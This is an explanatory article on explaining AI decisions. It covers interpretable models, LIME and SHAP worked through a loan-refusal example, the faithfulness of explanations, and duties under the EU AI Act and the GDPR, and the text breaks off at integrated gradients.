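# Explaining AI decisions: what explanations are for before release and after an incident

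## What an explanation of an AI decision is

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, in terms a person can follow, of why an AI system gave a particular output or why it behaves as it does in general. Organisations use such systems to score loan applicants, read medical scans, estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and drive cars. The field that tries to supply these explanations, called explainable AI (XAI), is older than the technology that now dominates. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, could already list which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. This was possible because people had written the rules, and most of the difficulty since then has come from systems without hand-written rules.

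### Written software and trained models

In conventional software, a programmer writes the instructions. If a bank's program refuses every applicant below a certain income, a line in the code compares the applicant's income with that figure, and anyone who reads that line knows why the program refused the applicant.

In machine learning, by contrast, developers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers (the parameters, or weights) and run a procedure that changes those numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. This procedure is called training, and its result is a model. The most common form today is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Two banks could run the same code and reach opposite decisions about the same applicant, because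 a model's behaviour depends on the numbers it learned.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, contrast the engineering of safety-critical software with the training of a model. Engineers of safety-critical software define the key requirements and refine them at every stage, from design through code to tests. Developers of a trained model measure its performance against criteria such as the number of false alarms, adjust it, and measure again. These measurements show how often the model is right on the test examples, and developers can do all of this without knowing how it reaches its outputs.

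Handing over the model does not necessarily help either. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish several complaints that people tend to confuse. A model can be secret because its owner will not show it, inscrutable because its rules are too many, too complex and too interdependent for anyone to follow, or nonintuitive because people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold. They also cite a real credit-scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. Applicants with less than six months at their present address got 39 points. Those with six months to just under a year and a half got 30, the next group (up to about three and a half years) got 27, and nobody got 39 again before seven and a half years. Anyone can apply that table, but it is hard to see why two years at an address should earn fewer points than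 two months.

### Transparency, interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Transparency is the availability of information about a system's data, design, tests, internals and records. Explanations draw on this information, but a file of a billion weights does not by itself tell a reader why a model made a decision. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses the word more strictly, to mean a person's understanding of how a model works. This can concern whether someone can work through the whole model by hand in reasonable time, whether each part has a meaning, or whether the training procedure is known to settle on a single solution. Training is known to do so for simple linear models, but not for deep neural networks.

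One way to get from information to understanding is to build an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a small scoring table, which is simple enough for a person to read directly and so needs no separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the standard example. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts about as accurately.

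Rudin thinks that people should mostly use interpretable models in high-stakes settings, and that the supposed loss of accuracy is often a myth. McDermid and colleagues regard interpretable models as less powerful than many alternatives, and would accept a more complex model where its performance matters and other methods can help explain it. The disagreement is partly about kinds of data. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities like age or income, and she grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

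A simple form does not guarantee a readable model, either. Lipton points out that a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training and which usually approximates the model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model functions internally, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns how the model behaved and why. Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a simple explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If the explanation agrees with the model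 in only 90% of cases, the user does not know in which cases to distrust it.

That argument is strong against explanations meant to stand in for an entire model, but weaker against modest claims about a single case. The claim "The same application with lower debts would have passed" leaves out nearly everything about the model but may still be exactly true, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the application again with lower debts.

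### The whole model or one decision, and when

Explanations differ in scope. A model-wide (or global) explanation describes how a model behaves across its whole range of inputs, while a per-decision (or local) explanation gives the reason it produced one output for one input.

McDermid and colleagues also distinguish explanations by whether they arrive before, with or after a decision. Before release there is no particular decision to explain, so the explanation has to be model-wide. It may go into an assurance case (also called a safety case), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An explanation that accompanies a decision is per-decision, and it has to reach someone who has time to use it. McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers of automated cars would benefit much. After a decision, someone may want to contest it, or investigators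 may need to explain an incident, an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm. Investigators need both per-decision and model-wide explanations, because they want to know why this output occurred and whether the model would do the same to others. They also need someone to have kept the input and the version of the model that processed it.

### One refused loan, four different whys

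In a hypothetical case, a woman who has lived at her address for eight months applies for a loan. The lender's model estimates a 55 percent chance that she will default. The lender refuses everyone above 50 percent, so it refuses her, and she asks why.

The lender could tell her which inputs mattered, such as her debts and her short time at the address. A method that assesses how much each input contributed to an output is called feature attribution. US credit law requires something similar. As Selbst and Barocas described the rules in 2018, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, and the official sample form lists 24 possible reasons, including "length of residence".

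Such a reason can be accurate without helping her. Under the 1980 points table, her eight months of residence would have earned 30 points. If she had taken "length of residence" as advice to wait a year, she would have earned only 27 when she reapplied. Choosing which reasons to give is also a problem. Taylor imagined a system that adds up points for eight factors, and an applicant who misses the threshold by one point. A better value on any of the eight would have got this applicant through, so all eight are principal reasons, and any shorter list is arbitrary.

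Or the lender could give her a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the idea for automated decisions. If each applicant is a point in a space with one dimension for each input, and a boundary separates the refusals from the approvals, the counterfactual is the nearest point on the other side. Someone has to decide how to measure distance, such as how many months at an address count as much as a given amount of debt, and Selbst and Barocas found no guidance on this in the law. The nearest point may also be useless to her, for instance if it would require her to be ten years older.

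When a counterfactual works, it shows her what she could do differently next time, which *Explaining Explanations in AI* lists among the typical concerns of the people affected. But it takes the decision rule as given. As Selbst and Barocas read them, Wachter and colleagues concede that contesting a decision probably also requires knowing the logic behind it.

She may then ask why eight months at an address should count against anybody. The model learned that rule in training because recent movers defaulted more often in the lender's old records. This may reflect something lasting about recent movers, or one careless branch may have happened to lend to many of them. In the second case, the rule is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the test data for a reason that will not hold in use.

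The best-known real example of a shortcut comes from medicine, and is discussed by Lipton and by Selbst and Barocas. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model of pneumonia risk had linked asthma with a lower chance of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had relied on the model to decide who could wait, these patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their death rate.

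Even a complete history of the training doesn't explain why the lender chose this rule. Someone decided that the model should predict default rather than profit per applicant, and someone set the cut-off at 50 percent. Selbst and Barocas imagine a local credit union that sends everybody between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer. Our applicant, with the same 55 percent from the same model, would get a human review there. Inspecting the model won't reveal the reasons for these choices, because they are in policies, memos and people's memories, so Selbst and Barocas want companies to document such choices.

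### Causes and justifications

When the applicant asks about the lender's policy, she probably wants to know whether the refusal was acceptable, as well as how the policy came about. A causal explanation describes how the output was produced, but she also needs a justification, which gives good reasons for it. McDermid and colleagues maintain that XAI methods provide only causal descriptions. A method may show that an input carried a large weight, and it carries that weight because this made the model more accurate in training. Whether the input *ought* to carry weight is a question for the people who built and approved the model.

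In practice, people tend to judge a model's rule by whether it seems sensible or absurd. Selbst and Barocas show that this intuition fails when a rule is not obviously either. A doctor would catch a model that treats asthma as protection against pneumonia, because the idea is absurd on its face. But if the model relied on a history of skin cancer, the doctor would have no ready explanation for the link, and it could still be real. Selbst and Barocas also borrow an example from the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who cites a finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer who scores applicants on this can explain each score fully and still not know whether the practice is defensible.

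A reason can also justify a decision without having caused it. The lender might truthfully tell our applicant that her debts are high, which is a good reason to refuse a loan, when the model's output actually depended on her address.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous. When a judge sees a prediction of reoffending, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because the judge will act on it.

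Their thought experiment shows that an explanation can help users without being faithful. A tool highlights the words that supposedly drove a model's answer, but it actually picks random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the tool than without it, because highlighted punctuation signals a wrong answer, yet every highlight is false. Neither users' performance nor their opinion of an explanation can therefore measure faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

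Agreement with the model's outputs is not enough either. Rudin notes that most models for predicting reoffending use age and criminal history and do not use race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a stand-in model with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black" could reproduce the predictions fairly well while misdescribing what the original model computes. This example counts against an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. They aim more to make this assumption explicit than to defend it, and they expect that no method will ever prove strictly faithful on every input. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful *enough* for a given task or region of inputs. That seems right, though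 someone must still decide what counts as enough when a prison term depends on the output.

### Language models and agents

The loan model takes in a form and returns a number. A language model, such as ChatGPT, is trained on very large amounts of writing and continues the text it is given, a word or part of a word at a time. Because its output is language, it can write an explanation of its own answer on request, and that explanation will usually read well.

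Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. They differ with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Researchers with access to the model can record activations, but they have no labels to show what each number represents.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. What people call its decision may be the last of many steps, each based on the results of earlier ones, so an explanation has to cover the sequence.

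Many recent language models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. This text may not be faithful, even though it comes from the model itself, in plain words, along with the decision. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness as the degree to which the written steps capture the model's internal decision process, and warns against confusing this with another common use of the word, for output that sticks to what the user supplied. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that the question of faithfulness remains unsettled because the internal process cannot be observed directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and the results can differ from one task or model to the next.

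## Who asks for explanations, when, and for what purpose

People other than the refused loan applicant might also want the lender's model explained. A regulator may have wanted an explanation before the lender started using the model. A loan officer may want one while deciding whether to follow its output, and a court may want one years later. McDermid and colleagues tried to sort such requests by who makes them, when, and for what purpose. They hypothesize that an engineer can tell from the purpose which kind of explanation to produce.

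### Eight groups and six purposes

One analysis covers eight groups outside the team that builds a system. Prediction-recipients, such as mortgage applicants, hospital patients and offenders in custody, are affected by the system's outputs but do not operate it. End users, such as drivers, operate the system and are affected by its outputs. Expert users, such as clinicians, operate it on other people's behalf and may have to answer for acting on its recommendations. Service providers submit the system for approval and vouch for it once it is in use. The remaining groups are regulators, accident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers, who sometimes impose stricter standards than the regulator does.

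These groups want explanations for six purposes. *Clarity* means understanding the model or its output. *Compliance* means showing, or checking, that a system meets the law or good practice. *Confidence* means deciding how far to rely on an output before acting on it. *Consent and control* covers people who want to know what they are agreeing to, and drivers who need to understand why they have to take over from an automated car. *Challenge* means contesting a particular output. *Continual improvement* means changing the system so that it works better or a failure does not recur. McDermid and colleagues treat clarity as a precondition for the other five, and few people want it for its own sake.

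They then match six of the groups to purposes, times and kinds of explanation, roughly as follows.

| Who asks | Purposes | When | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | Model-wide |
| Service provider | Confidence, compliance, sometimes continual improvement | Before deployment | Model-wide |
| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, continual improvement | After the incident | Model-wide and per-decision |
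| Expert user | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | With the decision | Model-wide and per-decision |
| End user | Consent and control, challenge | With the decision | Per-decision |
| Prediction-recipient | Challenge | With the decision | Per-decision |

Most of these people also need an account of the data. For example, a regulator might ask whether an automated car's training data include every type of road junction in the country where it will drive. The last row of the table is a little odd, because McDermid and colleagues elsewhere place challenges after the decision. They also add that legal proceedings may call for a later explanation.

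The researchers based the scheme on their own experience working with developers, industry and regulators. They present it as a starting point and would like to see empirical studies of whether these groups have these needs.

### Other accounts of why anyone needs an explanation

In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations when they have not completely specified the problem a model is supposed to solve. Sorting letters by postal code needs no explanation, because engineers have studied the problem well and validated the systems in real use. But nobody can list every situation an automated car will meet, and nobody has turned fairness into a complete formula. Sometimes the target a model optimises is only a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might optimise patients' cholesterol and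 ignore whether they are likely to keep taking the treatment. A doctor who could see how the system worked might notice that gap, which a better score on the target would not reveal.

Lipton traces the demand for explanation to a mismatch between what developers measure, usually accuracy on test data, and what matters when people use the model. He also points out that people who ask for interpretability want different things, including trust, knowledge of causes and fair treatment, and that a method that provides one may not provide the others.

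Incomplete specification accounts well for why regulators want explanations, but less well for why people challenging a decision want them. Suppose a lender had specified its goal completely and its model predicted default as accurately as possible. A refused applicant would still have reason to ask why, because her file might contain somebody else's debt, and even a perfect model would use the wrong figure. Even if her file were correct, many people would say that an organisation owes reasons to someone it turns away. McDermid and colleagues lean this way, since they call all six purposes broadly ethical and connect them with what people and organisations owe one another. If they are right, the applicant would still need an explanation even if better engineering removed the need for some others.

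Markus Langer and colleagues (2021) argue in *What Do We Want from Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* that an explanation has to produce understanding in a particular reader before it can serve that reader's purpose. A text that works for a developer may do nothing for a patient. They also distinguish between a system having a property and people being able to tell that it does. A credit model could be fair without any applicant being able to check, and an explanation mainly helps with the checking.

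### Single cases before release, general patterns afterwards

In McDermid and colleagues' table, the split between model-wide explanations before release and per-decision explanations afterwards is only approximate. After release, investigators get both kinds. Before release, per-decision explanations are marked as not applicable for regulators, yet two of the three methods suggested for regulators start from individual inputs. One uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. For example, a little added noise may stop a model from recognising a stop sign in an image that looks unchanged to a person. The other identifies influential instances, the training examples that did most to shape the model.

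Model-wide explanations help before release. In McDermid and colleagues' medical example, these explanations exposed differences between two models of nearly equal accuracy. But a model-wide explanation is often an average, which can hide differences between cases. Suppose that a longer time at one address raises the estimated risk by ten points for half of all applicants and lowers it by ten points for the other half. A chart of the average effect would show a flat line, and an assessor might conclude that the model ignores length of residence. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes the partial dependence plot, a common chart that averages in this way, and a companion chart that shows such differences by drawing a separate curve for every case.

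An assessor may also care about *which* cases a model gets right, a point Lipton makes about trust. If a model fails only on scans that also puzzle radiologists, a hospital loses little by relying on it. Another model with the same accuracy might occasionally miss an obvious tumour, and the hospital would have to look at individual failures to tell the two apart.

Investigators have the opposite difficulty when they have an explanation of only one decision. The applicant may learn that she would have got the loan with a different postcode, but nobody knows whether the same is true of anyone else until someone runs other applications. She may have been a borderline case, or the model may be refusing people across a whole district. McDermid and colleagues note that lawyers and courts might want model-wide explanations to see whether a model shows systematic bias. Accident investigators also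 have to recommend ways to avoid similar events, in the same system or similar ones, and they can't do that well from a single output.

Explanations before release and after an incident differ mostly in which cases they cover. Before release, an assessor can invent cases and run as many as time allows. After an incident, investigators have to explain the case that occurred, and they depend on whoever kept the records. This difference is less clear for a system in daily use. McDermid and colleagues suggest that explanations of individual decisions could be used in a "dynamic" assurance case, in which a company keeps comparing how the system behaves with the assumptions that justified its release. If a carmaker had argued that its model recognises pedestrians by their shape, and explanations of the model's decisions on the road indicated that it relied on something else, the carmaker would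 have to revise the argument.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties relevant here concern high-risk systems. Some are covered by EU product-safety laws that require independent checks, and others have uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring.

Sovrano and colleagues find three layers of explanation in it:

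- The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, must prepare technical documentation on its design, logic, parameters and performance. They read this as a demand for a model-wide explanation before release.
- The provider must also supply instructions for use. These cover the system's abilities and limits, how to interpret its outputs, and how people should oversee it. This layer calls for both kinds of explanation, before and after release.
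- The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must give people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This layer, in Article 86, is per-decision and comes afterwards, and it covers only systems on the list of uses.

Two further duties matter most when something goes wrong. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. After a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, the provider must report to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it, and investigate. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, the provider must tell the authorities first.

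These provisions serve most of McDermid and colleagues' purposes. The documentation serves compliance, the instructions serve confidence and control, the individual's right serves challenge, and the incident rules serve continual improvement. Consent is largely missing, since none of the provisions lets the loan applicant refuse to have a model score her.

### When the duties apply

Many of these duties do not bind anyone yet. They were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them by adopting an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators say that delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the new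 date is 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of uses and 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products.

The postponement covers documentation, logging and instructions for use. It is less clear whether it also covers incident reports and the individual's right to an explanation. The later chapter that contains these duties is not in the list of new dates, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026.

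That reading probably has little practical effect. Both duties concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date, unless the design changes significantly from that date on. Every credit-scoring model now in use belongs to this group. The loan applicant therefore probably can't rely on the Act's right to an explanation before December 2027.

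Under the clause for older systems, a private lender that installs a model in November 2027 and never changes its design could stay outside these rules for as long as it keeps the model. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus also gives more power to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model, the kind of model behind chatbots, when the same company or group develops both the model and the system. Exceptions include some systems of financial institutions and the police. Providers of high-risk systems under its supervision must send it their serious-incident reports. Its officials may order a company to provide access to a system and explanations of it, inspect offices, question staff, and require the company to keep data. A company that answers with incorrect, incomplete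 or misleading information risks a fine. This comes close to a legal penalty for unfaithful explanations, at least those given to the AI Office.

### Data protection and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The applicant can already use an older right. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes certain fully automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. *Unlocking the Black Box* (Pavlidis, 2024) cites a 2020 study for the European Parliament that found no concrete obligations on explainable AI in the GDPR. The study recommended requiring organisations to make their best effort to tell people which factors led to an unfavourable decision, in enough detail for them to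 contest it.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what explanation a person can demand after an automated decision, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's creditworthiness insufficient. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court thought it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

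This last suggestion resembles Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual explanations. The word "actually" seems to rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, though the Court did not say how to test for faithfulness. If an agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests in each case.

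The GDPR right applies to fully automated decisions, while the AI Act's right also covers decisions in which a person used a high-risk system's output. If a loan officer had looked at the applicant's score before refusing her, she might have a weaker case under the GDPR today but a stronger one under the AI Act later.

The United Kingdom's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also describes six types of explanation in *Task 1* of its guidance on what to tell people about AI decisions. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision, and a responsibility explanation names who is accountable for it. The ICO tells organisations to prioritise these two in most cases. The other four cover data, fairness, safety and performance, and the system's wider impact, and their importance depends on the setting. A system that sorts complaints for a luxury retailer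 needs far less explanation than one that sorts patients in critical care. The ICO wants organisations to decide which explanations to prioritise before they design or buy a system.

The ICO gives the example of a hiring filter trained on data in which people who went to all-male schools more often reached highly paid executive posts. The filter may therefore discriminate against applicants who are not men. A rejected woman could receive an accurate list of the factors that counted against her and still not know whether the filter treats women worse than men. The ICO says she also needs a fairness explanation, and an employer can't produce one from her application alone. McDermid and colleagues assign only per-decision explanations to people in her position, which looks too narrow for this case.

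### Whether existing methods meet these duties

Sovrano and colleagues compared the AI Act's requirements with ten widely used explanation methods that work with many kinds of model. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Robustness is whether the explanation holds up when the input changes slightly or someone tries to manipulate it. Complexity covers the explanation's length and level of detail. They then judged which properties each part of the Act requires. On their reading, explanations to affected people and technical documentation must both be faithful and stable, but the explanations must be short and the documentation detailed.

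A method also had to fit the scope and timing of the duty. For technical documentation, the comparison excluded methods that explain only single outputs, and for explanations to individuals, it excluded the partial dependence plot. This applies the simple before-and-after rule quite strictly. The rule may fit what a document must contain, but it would be a poor guide to how an assessor should look for faults.

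The researchers score each method by first averaging its marks under each heading, with a weight of 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. They then take the plain average of the headings. SHAP, a feature-attribution method based on game theory, came first for all three groups of duties, with 0.80 out of 1 for explanations to individuals. The researchers gave it top marks for faithfulness on the assumption that it is calculated exactly, and they acknowledge that the approximations people often use can be less faithful.

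A weakness of the scoring is that a high mark for brevity can make up for a low one for stability. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, ranks second for explanations to individuals even though its explanation may change from one run to the next. On marks divided by five, it earned 1.0 for brevity and 0.7 for faithfulness. For stability, which Sovrano and colleagues consider mandatory, it got the lowest possible mark, which they define as "not exhibited" and which counts as 0.2. It got 0.6 for resistance to manipulation, which they treat as a partial requirement. Its robustness score is therefore (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5, or about 0.33, and its average across the three headings is 0.68. A court seems unlikely to accept that trade-off if two applicants with nearly identical files find that they were given different reasons.

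Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that the marks are tentative. ChatGPT drafted them, the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature, and the results compare these ten methods only with one another. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but this does not test the marks, which are more doubtful than the weights. The researchers also state that a high score does not prove compliance. The exercise is best read as a shortlist of methods to try and a useful translation of vague legal phrases into properties that engineers can test.

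### Who owes the explanation and who holds the evidence

Even an ideal explanation method needs the right model and the right input. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, argues that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks what it needs to do so. A decision may result from a chain of models, data sources, software services, business rules and human interventions, and different companies may control different parts of that chain. For example, a lender's scoring software might come from one company and rely on a language model hosted by another.

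Companies that connect an AI service to their own software often log its inputs and outputs. According to Piernot, they often don't log the model version, the prompt (the instructions given to the model), the retrieved documents, the settings, the thresholds or any later processing. The lender's decision to refuse the applicant depended on a threshold as well as a score. If the lender had recorded only the 55 percent estimate, it might be unable to show later that the threshold that day was 50 percent. The host may also have replaced the model since then, so an explanation based on rerunning her application might describe a different model's output.

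This gap matters because, under the AI Act, the deployer owes the applicant an explanation but the provider writes the technical documentation. The deployer can count on receiving only the instructions for use. A lender can use these to interpret outputs in general, but not to find out which settings or retrieved documents affected a particular application.

In the Austrian case, the phone operator turned the customer away, but the credit agency knew how the assessment worked. The GDPR let the customer ask the agency directly, partly because of a 2023 Court of Justice ruling about the German agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. This helps customers more when one supplier produces a decisive score than when five suppliers each contribute something and no single contribution is decisive.

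The AI Office's power to make a company retain data could close part of the gap, but it covers only the systems the Office supervises, and an order can't recover records the company has already deleted. The Act's logging rules set minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Logs for other high-risk systems must help people identify risks and monitor operation, but a company has some room to decide what that requires. The minimum retention period is six months, so if an applicant first complains eight months after a refusal, the lender may have lawfully deleted the logs.

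## How explanations are computed

Even a lender that kept the application, the model version and the threshold still needs a procedure for turning these records into an explanation. Different procedures can produce different but correct explanations of the same refusal because they address different questions.

A hypothetical lender's model with only two inputs is enough to show this. The model estimates an applicant's risk of default from whether she has a low income and whether she has missed a payment, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 25%.

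| Low income | Missed payment | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | Approved |
| Yes | No | 20% | Approved |
| No | Yes | 30% | Refused |
| Yes | Yes | 60% | Refused |

The applicant has a low income and a missed payment. A low income alone adds 10 percentage points to the baseline risk of 10%, and a missed payment alone adds 20. Together they add 50, which is 20 more than the sum of their separate effects. The methods below differ mainly in how they treat those 20 points.

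### Local surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model that stands in for a complex one. LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, builds a surrogate that only has to be right near one particular input. It works as follows:

1. Describe the input as a set of parts that a person would recognise, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image.
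2. Create many variants of the input by removing parts at random.
3. Run the original model on every variant and record its outputs.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real input.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation *g* that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the original model, π measures closeness to the real input, L measures how badly *g* matches *f* nearby, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues simply set a maximum number of words.

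For the loan, "removing" the low income means replacing it with an adequate one. Suppose LIME tries all four combinations equally often. With equal weights, the best linear fit gives the missed payment 30 points and the low income 20. If each change to the applicant's real file halves a variant's weight, the figures become 33.3 and 23.3, and if each change cuts the weight to a tenth, they become 38.2 and 28.2. The explanation therefore depends partly on what the user counts as close to the real file, which can't be determined from the loan data.

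LIME identifies the features that push the output up or down for inputs similar to a given one, which can be very useful to a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism and was right on 94% of test posts. For one post, the words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism group, so the model had learned a shortcut that couldn't be detected from its accuracy alone.

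LIME cannot explain some model behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the colour runs through the whole image. LIME's straight-line surrogate may also fit badly if the model's output bends sharply even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the variants and showing the user the result. Because LIME draws the variants at random, a second run may produce a somewhat different list. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this kind of uncertainty.

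### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a gain among players who earned it together. To explain a model's output, researchers treat the features as the players. The gain is the difference between the model's output for an applicant and the average output expected without knowing any of her features.

The calculation adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each one's contribution. If the low income comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 20%, a contribution of 10 points. If it comes second, after the missed payment, it raises the risk from 30% to 60%, a contribution of 30 points. Its average is 20. The missed payment contributes 20 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its average is 30. The two averages add up to 50 points, the difference between 10% and 60%.

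For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include *i*, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which the features in S, and no others, come before *i*. With two features, each of the two orderings counts for one half. The second bracket is what *i* adds once the features in S are known.

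Lundberg and Lee (2017) made the method popular under the name SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They consider all methods that explain an output as a sum of credits, one for each feature, and prove that Shapley values are the only credits with three properties:

- The credits add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy).
- A feature that is absent from the input gets no credit (missingness).
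- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's credit does not fall (consistency).

LIME belongs to the same family, but Lundberg and Lee found that it lacks some of these properties because its weights are hand-picked. In the example with halved weights, LIME's surrogate gives the applicant a risk of 57.8%, while the model's output was 60%. A version called Kernel SHAP runs the same kind of regression with weights chosen to produce the Shapley values. For the loan, the regression is constrained to give 10% with neither problem and 60% with both, and the coefficients are 20 and 30.

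These properties make Shapley values easier to defend than arbitrary weights, but the values do not show the applicant what would happen if she changed something. Without the missed payment, the model would put her risk at 20% and the lender would approve her. She might instead subtract the missed payment's 30 points from 60% and conclude that she would be refused with a risk of 30%. That subtraction gives the wrong result because the calculation split the 20 points from the combination equally between the two features, while removing either feature removes all 20.

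Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) address this in *Explainable AI for Trees* by reporting such combinations separately. The low income would then get 10 points, the missed payment 20, and the pair 20. This is clearer, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features. A model with 30 features has 435 pairs.

Most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so an explanation method must also choose how to handle features it treats as unknown. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the model's average output among people who share the known features, and then suggest a simpler approximation that treats the features as independent. These can give different explanations if, for example, a model ignores income and looks only at missed payments, but people with low incomes miss more payments. The original definition gives income some credit, because learning that someone has a low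 income raises the expected output, while the approximation gives it none. The approximation better describes what the model computes, but it also runs the model on artificial combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

Exact calculation also takes a lot of computing time, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million with 20 features. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values from a sample, and Lundberg and colleagues later found a fast exact algorithm for models built from decision trees. On their kidney disease data, they estimated that accurate sampling would take almost two days of processor time for ordinary Shapley values and more than three years for the values for pairs of features. Many users of neural networks therefore lack the time or computing power for the exact calculation that Sovrano and colleagues assumed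 when they scored SHAP.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. Gradients take little computation in neural networks, because training relies on them. But the gradient at the applicant's file can be misleading. Suppose risk rises with debt up to £20,000 and then stays level. For someone who owes £40,000, a slightly higher or lower debt makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and the debt appears irrelevant, although it may have caused the refusal.

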